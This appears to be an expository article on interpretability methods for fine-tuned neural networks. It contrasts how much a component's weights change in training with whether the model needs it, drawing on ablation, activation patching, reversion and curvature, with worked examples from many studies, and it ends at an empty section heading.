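# Which parts of a trained model matter: how much a part changed in training versus whether the model needs it

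## What does it mean for a part of a model to change, and for the model to need it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm sets their values by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its output, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, many thousands of times. Researchers often want to know which parts of the network produce a behaviour it learned in training. They can easily compute how much each part changed by comparing copies of the weights saved before and after training. To find out whether the behaviour survives without a part, they have to run an experiment, and the results often differ from what the amount of change would suggest.

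### Parts of a network and ways of training one

The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. In a transformer, the design used in today's language models and many image models, a layer (or block) has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. A layer can therefore behave differently after training even if its own weights never changed, because earlier parts of the model now add different results to the stream.

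A component is any named part of a network, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a chosen set of weights. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) worked with Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 24 layers, each containing 16 heads and one MLP block. That makes 408 components (384 heads and 24 MLP blocks), and counting smaller parts such as neurons would give many more.

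Training from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model, which has already had a long general training, and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. Their checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before training.

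Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is far smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. As *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the change also stays at exactly zero on every matrix without an adapter.

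### How far a part has moved

The update to a weight matrix is its value after the training under study minus its value before, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. Movement is the size of this update, which can be measured in several ways.

Absolute distance is the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$: square every individual change, add up the squares, take the root. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes it over the four attention matrices of each layer together. The number grows with the count of weights, so Zhang and his co-authors divided it by the square root of that count, and they also recorded the largest change to any single weight. A third option, which Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, adopt, compares the update with the size of the original matrix:

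$$\rho = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{\text{before}}\|_F}.$$

These measures can rank the same parts differently. Take three imaginary layers in which every weight starts with magnitude 0.02.

| Layer | What happened | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 weights, each moved by 0.001 | 1.00 | 5% | 0.001 |
| B | 10,000 weights, each moved by 0.004 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.004 |
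| C | 10,000 weights, one moved by 0.08 | 0.08 | 4% | 0.08 |

Layer A changed most by absolute distance, layer B by relative distance, and layer C by largest single change. In real models, different measures sometimes agree. *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) compares the mean, the median, and the 90th and 99th percentiles of the absolute change, and the same matrix type, in the MLP block, ranks first on all four. But a claim that some part "changed most" is incomplete without the measure used.

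There is also no standard amount of movement that counts as large. When Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP to recognise patterns in financial charts, the value-output part of attention moved by about 1% of its original size. When Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned CROMA, a model for satellite data, to map crops, the update was larger than the original weights ($\rho$ of 1.33 in attention and 1.45 in the MLP blocks). Within a single physics model, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) found that early layers moved by less than 2% and deep ones by more than 10%. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports two versions of a 120-billion-parameter model that both moved by about 0.003% but gained different amounts on benchmarks.

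Some weights appear unchanged after training because of how computers store numbers. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that when models were first fine-tuned with their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant bits, 77–98% of the weights never changed. Most of the adjustments were so small that they were lost to rounding. With the weights in 32-bit numbers, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Measuring change also requires the right starting point. Altaf found that a released fine-tuned version of the language model OLMo 2 1B does not descend from the main released base model. Its apparent ancestor was a checkpoint on a side branch, and subtracting the wrong base would have produced a meaningless "update" that still looked much like a real one.

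The size of a weight change doesn't capture its direction, which also matters. In experiments by Turkoglu and colleagues, random updates disturbed the dominant structure of the weights far less than fine-tuning updates of the same size. What a component computes can also change while its weights stay the same, because its inputs may have changed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, measured how far attention patterns and layer representations shifted in four language models on six datasets. The layers that shifted most were not necessarily the ones with the highest estimated causal importance. This result is relevant here, but it concerns activations (the values that flow through the network during a run), so it doesn't show how far the weights moved.

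### Needing a component and needing its update

Even a perfect measurement of how a part changed in training shows only how its weights moved. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, traces most of the change in one matrix of layer 19 to a single direction, but notes that locating the change this precisely does not establish what it computes. Finding that out requires intervening on the model, and "need" can then mean two different things.

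A model needs a component if the behaviour fails when the component is removed, which ablation tests. It needs the update to a component if the behaviour fails when that component is returned to its earlier weights while everything else keeps its trained weights, which reversion tests.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a network can need a layer while hardly needing what training changed in it. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights. Resetting the first layer badly hurt accuracy, but resetting any other layer reduced it only slightly. When they instead replaced a layer's weights with new random numbers from the same distribution, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whichever layer they chose. So the network needed the particular random weights its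 later layers had started with, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to them during training.

Conversely, a model could need the update to a component without needing the component itself. Suppose that fine-tuning stops a model from doing something by silencing one head. Deleting the head then does no harm, since it no longer contributes, but restoring its earlier weights brings the unwanted behaviour back.

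The usual vocabulary for all this is necessary and sufficient. In the definitions of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when one removes the component, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. For updates, sufficient means that this update alone, added to the earlier model, brings the behaviour back. Real results come in degrees, and Liao and colleagues give each notion a number. Write $A$ for accuracy, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the model before and after fine-tuning, $V_C$ for the tuned model with component $C$ put back, and $K_C$ for the model that keeps only $C$'s update:

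$$\text{Nec}(C) = A(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - A(V_C), \qquad \text{Rec}(C) = \frac{A(K_C) - A(\theta_0)}{A(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - A(\theta_0)}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. If resetting one layer to its pretrained weights lowers accuracy to 85%, the necessity of that layer's update is 5 points. If keeping only that layer's update and resetting all the others gives 70%, its recovery is one half, because it restores 20 of the 40 points gained. Recovery measures the update's sufficiency only relative to the pretrained network, since the other layers still run with their pretrained weights.

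Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses an old example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have broken it, so each throw is sufficient and neither is necessary. Trained networks contain a lot of this redundancy, and tests that remove one component at a time will miss it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the reverse error, in which researchers show that intervening on some components is enough to shift a behaviour and then describe those components as the mechanism for it. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) emphasises, findings of necessity and sufficiency also depend on the intervention and inputs used. A claim that a component is necessary therefore needs to name the test, just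 as a claim that it changed most needs to name the measure.

### Movement and need, combined

Large or small movement can go with either answer about need, which gives four combinations.

Change and need often go together. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model that differ in how often their programs run out of time. Layers 24 to 36 hold slightly more than an equal share of the total weight change, and exchanging only layers 24 to 31 between the versions carries over about half of the difference in behaviour. The first two layers changed much less than average, and exchanging layers at either end of the network has almost no effect. These exchanges test whether the model needs the update to a layer. Testing whether it needs the layer itself would mean deleting the layer.

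It is easy to make part of a model change a lot without the model needing it, as Asiaee did in a small artificial transformer. Three heads carried the new behaviour. He copied them into three other heads and scaled the copies' output matrices down to a twentieth. Those heads then computed something very different from before, but almost none of it reached the output. A method that picked heads by how much their activations had changed often chose these decoys. Its overlap with the three heads that carried the behaviour fell to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.80 for a method that tested each head's effect on the output.

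The remaining case, a part that changes little in training but that the model needs, is probably the easiest to overlook. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models several sentences such as "the apple is in box F" and asked what box F contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. The researchers had found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task as accurately as the whole model when every other head was neutralised. In the fine-tuned versions, the same 72 heads alone still reached 72–73%, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. This shows that the original heads can produce most of the improved performance, but not whether other heads could replace them.

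The experiment concerns what the heads do, not how far they moved. In the extreme case, such a head could be in a layer without a LoRA adapter. Its weights would not change at all, so a ranking by movement would put it last, but the new behaviour might still collapse without it. Cases close to this one should be common if *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) is right that fine-tuning mostly makes small, localised changes and leaves pretrained capabilities largely intact.

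A small update can also be necessary. The blocks that Liao and colleagues trained in their chart model changed by roughly 1%, and the model's accuracy rose from 14% to 98%. Undoing the entire update would remove that gain.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Which parts matter?" can mean which parts the finished model uses, which parts must be free to change during training, or where an edit would work best. Evidence about one of these questions is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

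Asiaee tested whether the components a tuned model uses are a good guide to which layers to train. He fine-tuned Pythia-410M on three subjects, then copied the activations of single components from the tuned model into the original to measure how much of the gain each one recovered. On two of the subjects, five of the 408 components recovered more than 90% of it. (The gain was in the probability of the reference answer, and on one of those subjects 89% of it came from the marker that ends the answer, so the five components there mostly carry a learned tendency to stop.) He then trained LoRA adapters on a subset of layers, with the same number of trainable weights each time. On grade-school mathematics, layers chosen for their importance did slightly worse than random ones, with a test loss of 1.310 against 1.278. The layers that had moved most in full fine-tuning also scored 1.278, and spreading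 the adapter over all layers did best at 1.227. On the other two subjects, the layers chosen for importance beat random ones, but by less than the variation between training runs. Knowing which components the tuned model used therefore did not clearly help in choosing layers to train. The test was not quite fair to the importance-based choice, since he ranked layers by their attention heads alone, although MLP blocks had been among the most important components.

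The components a model needs can also change during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components two language models relied on for a task as they were fine-tuned. The set kept shifting, much more in attention than in the MLP blocks, even on a task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Freezing everything outside the set identified at the start may therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to use.

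Successfully editing a fact at a layer doesn't show that the model normally uses that layer to recall it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned and located the layers that carried each one. It then overwrote the facts at various layers with ROME, a method that makes a small targeted change to one MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding information about where the fact was located raised that only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer tested, including layers that seemed to have little to do with the fact. An intervention can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a case in which replacing activations along one direction changed the answer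 by activating such a pathway.

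## How do researchers test whether a part is needed?

Researchers test whether a trained model needs a part by changing only that part and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation and activation patching change the part's output while the model runs, whereas reversion and retention change its weights. With any of these methods, the result can depend on the researchers' choices, such as what they substitute for the removed output and which other parts they use for comparison.

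### An ablation, step by step

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested copying in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, by ablating single heads. Each prompt gave the model four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct continuation was the fourth word.

Researchers need to measure a behaviour with a score that falls when an ablation harms it. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these prompts right, typically giving the correct word a probability of about 44%. An ablation could lower that probability to 30% without making any other word more likely than the correct one, and accuracy would stay the same. On simple additions the model scored 0%, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

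The next step, which is easy to get wrong, is to replace the chosen component's output. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, sets the outputs side by side, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes all the heads. Huang set one head's output to zero before the mixing. Existing code that Huang audited instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance were almost uncorrelated (0.057, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

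Huang then measured the drop for each of the 144 heads,

$$\Delta_h = \overline{\log p}(\text{intact model}) - \overline{\log p}(\text{head } h \text{ ablated}),$$

on 100 examples, and picked the five heads with the largest drops. The largest of 144 noisy numbers will tend to be overestimates, so Huang measured these five again on 100 fresh examples. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, which amounts to cutting the probability of the correct word by about a third.

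Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm, so the last step is to compare the drop with the drops from removing other parts. Huang tested 1,000 random sets of five heads, and removing them caused an average drop of 0.029. Another 1,000 sets, with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five, caused an average drop of 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets caused a drop as large as the original five's 0.412. Matching the layers mattered because four of the original five heads were in the first two layers, which every later layer depends on.

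This shows that the five heads matter more than most for copying, but they could matter just as much for everything else. To check, Huang also ablated them on the additions. Ablating them harmed copying more than addition, but so did ablating about 8% of random sets of heads, by at least as wide a margin. In a larger rerun, that figure rose to 27%.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found this problem on a larger scale. They looked for circuits, meaning small groups of components responsible for a behaviour, in five language models on six tasks, and built the random comparison into their definition of necessity:

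$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

The test compares removing a circuit with removing a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks. If a model scores 80% intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. Most circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks passed this test. But removing a task's own circuit lowered the score only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits with one of the two search methods, and 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

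Removing another task's components for comparison can also weaken a result that looks convincing alone. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang identified heads that became active when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write out its reasoning. Zeroing these heads lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Zeroing heads associated with trivia questions instead lowered the score to zero on the AIME and three other benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and removing the trivia heads raised it to 50.0%. These results make it hard to conclude that either model specifically needs its new heads for reasoning.

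### What to put in place of the removed output

An ablation always substitutes some value for a component's output $A(x)$ on input $x$, because the rest of the network can't run without one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the following substitutes.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The information about $x$ and the component's usual average output |
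| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the average over many inputs | The variation between inputs |
| Resampled | $A(X')$, the output on another input drawn at random | The information about $x$, with information about $X'$ in its place |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a near-copy of $x$ with the relevant detail changed | Mainly the changed detail |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | The information about $x$, with as little other disturbance as a constant allows |

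The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when the component always returns $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter a lot. Suppose a head outputs 5 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 4. The result is $+1$ or $-1$, and this sign is all the information the head provides. Zero ablation gives the later layers $0 - 4 = -4$ every time, which has four times the magnitude of any value they have received before. Mean ablation gives them $4 - 4 = 0$, which removes the sign and changes nothing else.

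If we measure damage as the squared error in the result, zero ablation scores $(25 + 9)/2 = 17$ and mean ablation scores 1. So 16 of the 17 points come from removing the constant, which carries no information about the input. Resampling scores 2, because the random replacement is correct half the time and off by 2 the other half. The optimal constant here is 4, the same as the mean. In a real network, the optimal constant can differ from the mean because the later layers are not linear.

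Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm a substitute does by resembling a different input, or by conflicting with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training. All the methods in the table except the counterfactual one delete the same information, because their substitutes don't depend on $x$. Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant does the least damage of these methods, because the damage from a random substitute is an average of the damage from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. Any damage beyond the optimal constant's is therefore spoofing.

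In tests of GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something, optimal ablation of the median component did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage that the older methods measured in this model was a side effect of the values they substituted.

Zero ablation still shows what happens when a developer deletes a head to save computation, because deletion also removes the head's constant output. But it can greatly overestimate the information a component provides, and the size of the error varies between components. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), which compares two kinds of language model by zeroing heads, acknowledges that the difference it finds could in principle reverse under a gentler method. The choice of method doesn't always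 change the conclusion, however. Li and Subramani repeated their ablations using means instead of zeros and reached the same findings.

### Where the effect of an ablation may spread

When a head's output changes, later heads may copy different content and attend to different positions in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) separate these two effects in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, after "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

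In a full ablation, the researcher sets an attention head's output to zero and lets everything after it respond. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model normally and saves every head's attention pattern, which records how much that head draws on each position. In the second, the researcher sets the chosen head's output to zero and makes all the other heads use their saved patterns. The ablation then affects what later heads copy, but not where they copy it from.

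Olsson and colleagues mainly used the pattern-preserving version, in more than 50,000 ablations on small models. In models with attention layers only, fixed patterns make the rest of the calculation almost linear, so the drop comes close to the head's own contribution to the output. But the method misses a head's effect on where later heads attend. For example, an induction head depends on an earlier head that marks each position with the word before it, and these marks determine where the induction head attends. Fixing the patterns preserves that attention even when the earlier head is removed, so the earlier head could look unimportant even though the copying depends on it.

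### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the substitute from another run, chosen to differ in one respect. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and on a corrupted version in which the subject is unreadable. Copying one component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the model needs that component to answer "Paris". Copying in the other direction tests how much of the answer the component can restore. Apart from a detail about examples where the patch overshoots, the usual measure of restoration is

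$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The two runs can also come from two different models, as when Asiaee copied activations from a fine-tuned Pythia into the original.

The result depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. The standard method, which Hase and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-J, adds random noise to the subject. Using facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Li and Janson compared this method with replacing the subject with an optimal constant. Noise made the facts look more spread out than they were. With noise, the best group of five neighbouring attention layers restored 20% of the lost probability, and groups around layers 15 to 23 restored 7% on average. With the constant, the best group restored 43%, and those middle layers restored less than 2%.

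Patching every component takes one run of the model per component, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Different gradient methods can disagree. Li and Subramani used two of them to find circuits for the same task in the same model, and the two circuits shared on average 23% of their combined components. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

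### Learned gates

Testing heads one at a time ignores how they work together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead give every head a gate, a number $G_h$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and train all the gates at once while the model's weights stay fixed. The training minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

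The first term rewards good predictions on the task. The second weakly pushes the gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and shut when it is negative, because $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with $G_h$. Nam and colleagues train the gates once with each sign, from the same starting point. If a head makes no difference to the task, its gate opens or shuts according to the sign of $\lambda$. If the head does make a difference, the first term outweighs this push.

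| Type of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to shut |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ("facilitating") | near 1 | near 1 |
| Harmful ("interfering") | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 63% of attention heads were classified as irrelevant on questions about syntax and 65% on common-sense questions. On mathematics, 53% were classified as helpful. Removing heads in order of their scores changed performance in the direction expected from their labels.

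The labels were much less stable than those percentages suggest. When Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, 84% of heads were labelled helpful or harmful at least once. At most 1.5% of any model's heads were helpful in every run on syntax, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. The models seem to contain several sets of heads that can each do the easier tasks, and each run selects one of them. An "irrelevant" head is therefore one that the model can do without, given the other heads that the gates left open.

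A variant of the method trains the gates to spoil one version of a task and preserve another. Nam and colleagues gave a Llama model word tasks either as worked examples or as an instruction, and used five tasks to train the gates to spoil the instruction version. On a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. In this case, at least, the model needed some heads to follow the instruction but hardly needed them to learn from examples.

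### Tests on the weights

All the tests so far change what a component outputs. To test whether the model needs a component's update, researchers edit the weights instead, and one formula covers the main cases. With $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ again for the weights before and after training, and $m$ for a mask that holds a 0 or a 1 for every weight,

$$\theta(m) = \theta_0 + m \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0),$$

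where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask of all ones gives the trained model and a mask of all zeros the earlier one. Reversion of a component $C$ sets the mask to 0 on $C$ and 1 elsewhere. Retention does the opposite, keeping the update to $C$ and discarding every other. In a model trained with LoRA, reverting a layer simply means switching off its adapter.

The formula does not cover re-randomisation, which replaces a layer's weights with new random numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared re-randomisation with reversion, with no further training after either edit. They also reverted layers to checkpoints from later in training, which shows how early a layer's weights became good enough for the finished network. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it clearly hurt performance and "ambient" if it did not, but they set no fixed threshold between the two.

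Tests on weights also need matched controls. Liao and colleagues kept only the updates to the value and output matrices of attention, then compared the result with ten random selections of the same number of updated weights from each layer. On every dataset, the value-output updates recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of the ten random selections. This control matches the number of weights but not how much they changed, so the value and output matrices may have done better partly because their updates were larger.

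Small details also affect what such a test measures. An attention block has both matrices and biases, which are constants it adds to its outputs. When Liao and colleagues reverted the value-output part, they left one of its two sets of biases at the trained values, but when they retained the part, they kept both sets at those values. Their two tests are therefore not exact opposites.

### Removing parts in every combination

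Heads and layers may be the wrong units, since one head can do several jobs and one job can be spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues let an algorithm choose the units. They split every weight matrix of a small language model (67 million parameters in four layers) into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

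each the product of two vectors. A second network then predicts, for each word of the input, an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The training pushes these values down, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important on any given input.

To test the importance values, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which may take any value from the subcomponent's importance $g_c$ to 1. An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1, which leaves the subcomponent unchanged. An importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, and a mask of 0 removes the subcomponent completely. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers test random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

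Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test, although removing either one alone changes the output. Under the stricter rule, both count as important. The rule also covers backups: if either of two subcomponents can do a job, removing one at a time shows no damage, but removing both causes a failure, so they can't both have an importance of 0.

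The method identifies which parts of the final weights the model uses on a given input. It doesn't separate what a later round of training changed from what was already there. A model with 67 million parameters is also small, even compared with GPT-2.

### When two sets of parts overlap

Researchers often ablate a whole group of heads that share a property and attribute the damage to that property. This is unreliable when some of the heads also share a second property. If heads 1, 2 and 3 belong to one group, heads 3, 4 and 5 belong to another, and the model needs only head 3 for a behaviour, then removing either group breaks the behaviour and both groups look essential.

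Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a real case. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and researchers had credited this ability both to induction heads and to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples show. To find the second kind, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that they no longer showed a task, and patched in a head's average output from normal prompts:

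$$S(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

A high score means that this head's output alone raises the probability of the correct answer $y$.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, researchers compared the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads with the 2% that scored highest as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But in most models, the function-vector heads scored higher as induction heads than about 90–95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high as function-vector heads. The groups therefore looked separate at the 2% cut-off but overlapped more below it.

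Yin and Steinhardt then replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their mean outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads or function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. Next they removed the strongest induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors. In models above 1 billion parameters, this hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. So most of the apparent importance of induction heads in the first experiment came from heads that scored highly as both kinds. The second experiment shows that the larger models can do the tasks without the other induction heads while their main function-vector heads are in place, but it doesn't show that those induction heads do nothing.

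The choice of score mattered even more. Olsson and colleagues scored models by how much better they predict the 500th word of a text than the 50th, and traced most of that improvement in small models to induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt used this score in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arose because they used the term "in-context learning" for two different behaviours.

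### What an ablation cannot show

Even in a well-controlled test, the score can drop because the substitute is a value that the rest of the network never received in training, rather than because the model needs the part. Zero is the clearest case, but the mean of 4 in the example above is also a value that the head never outputs. Olsson and colleagues describe how removing a head could shift the inputs to an MLP block far enough to stop its neurons from working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role.

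Researchers also can't tell from a drop what the part computes. Huang does not claim that the five GPT-2 heads carry out the copying. The heads might find the repeated words or do some general processing that copying requires, and either would produce the same drop. Telling these apart takes further experiments, such as changing one feature of the input at a time or patching in outputs that should change the answer in a predictable way. Nam and colleagues state the same limit for their gates, which identify heads that matter without explaining why.

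A score that doesn't drop is just as ambiguous. It may be too coarse to show the harm, or other parts may make up for the removed one.

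## Why can a large change to the weights have little effect?

Putting a part of a model back to its earlier weights can barely raise the loss, the measure of error that training lowers, even when training changed those weights a lot. The simplest reason is that the loss is much more sensitive to some weights than to others, so changes of the same size can have different effects.

### Distance and sensitivity

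Suppose we shift the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. Let $\varphi(t) = L(\theta + t\Delta)$ be the loss a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between the two points. Expanding $\varphi$ in powers of $t$, stopping after the second power and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \;\approx\; g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ contains the curvature, which is how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. The first term is each weight's slope times its movement, summed over all the weights. The second is half the curvature along the direction of the shift, times the squared length of the shift.

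Once training has brought the loss close to a minimum, the slopes are nearly zero and the second term dominates. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write this term as $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of $\Delta$. The effect of a change to the weights therefore depends on both its size and the curvature in its direction. To estimate how much reverting a component would raise the loss, we set $\Delta$ to the negative of that component's update.

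Consider an imaginary model with two weights and the loss

$$L(a, b) = 50(a - 0.1)^2 + 0.005(b - 1)^2.$$

Training takes it from $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 0.505, to $(0.1, 1)$, where the loss is zero.

| Weight | Distance moved | Curvature | Cost of reverting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.1 | 100 | $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.5$ |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.01 | $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 1^2 = 0.005$ |

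Weight $b$ moves ten times further than weight $a$, but reverting it raises the loss only a hundredth as much. This is because the curvature of the loss along $b$ is 10,000 times smaller, which outweighs the 100-fold increase in squared distance.

In a real layer, sensitivity depends partly on the inputs. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, changing the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by $\delta$ changes that output by $\delta x_j$, as *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out. A weight whose input is nearly always zero can therefore change a lot with almost no effect. The change in output doesn't depend on the weight's original size, so measuring movement relative to that size does not correct for sensitivity. Some methods estimate sensitivity directly. For example, *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025) uses the diagonal of the Hessian, which holds one curvature per weight, to decide how large an adapter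 each matrix should get.

The formula is exact for the two-weight model because its loss is quadratic. In a neural network it holds only for small changes to the weights, and fine-tuning can make larger ones. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million parameters on general text, fine-tuned them on code, and compared the actual rise in loss on general text with the rise that the curvature term predicted. The two were close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, but at higher rates the formula increasingly overestimated the rise. Resetting a layer to its random starting weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, can be a larger change still, so its effect has to be measured by experiment.

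Watts and colleagues also pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards regions where the loss is flat. Fine-tuning these models on code raised their loss on general text by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary models fine-tuned to the same loss on code. The researchers attribute the smaller increase to lower curvature along the update, not to a shorter update.

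### What the optimiser contributes

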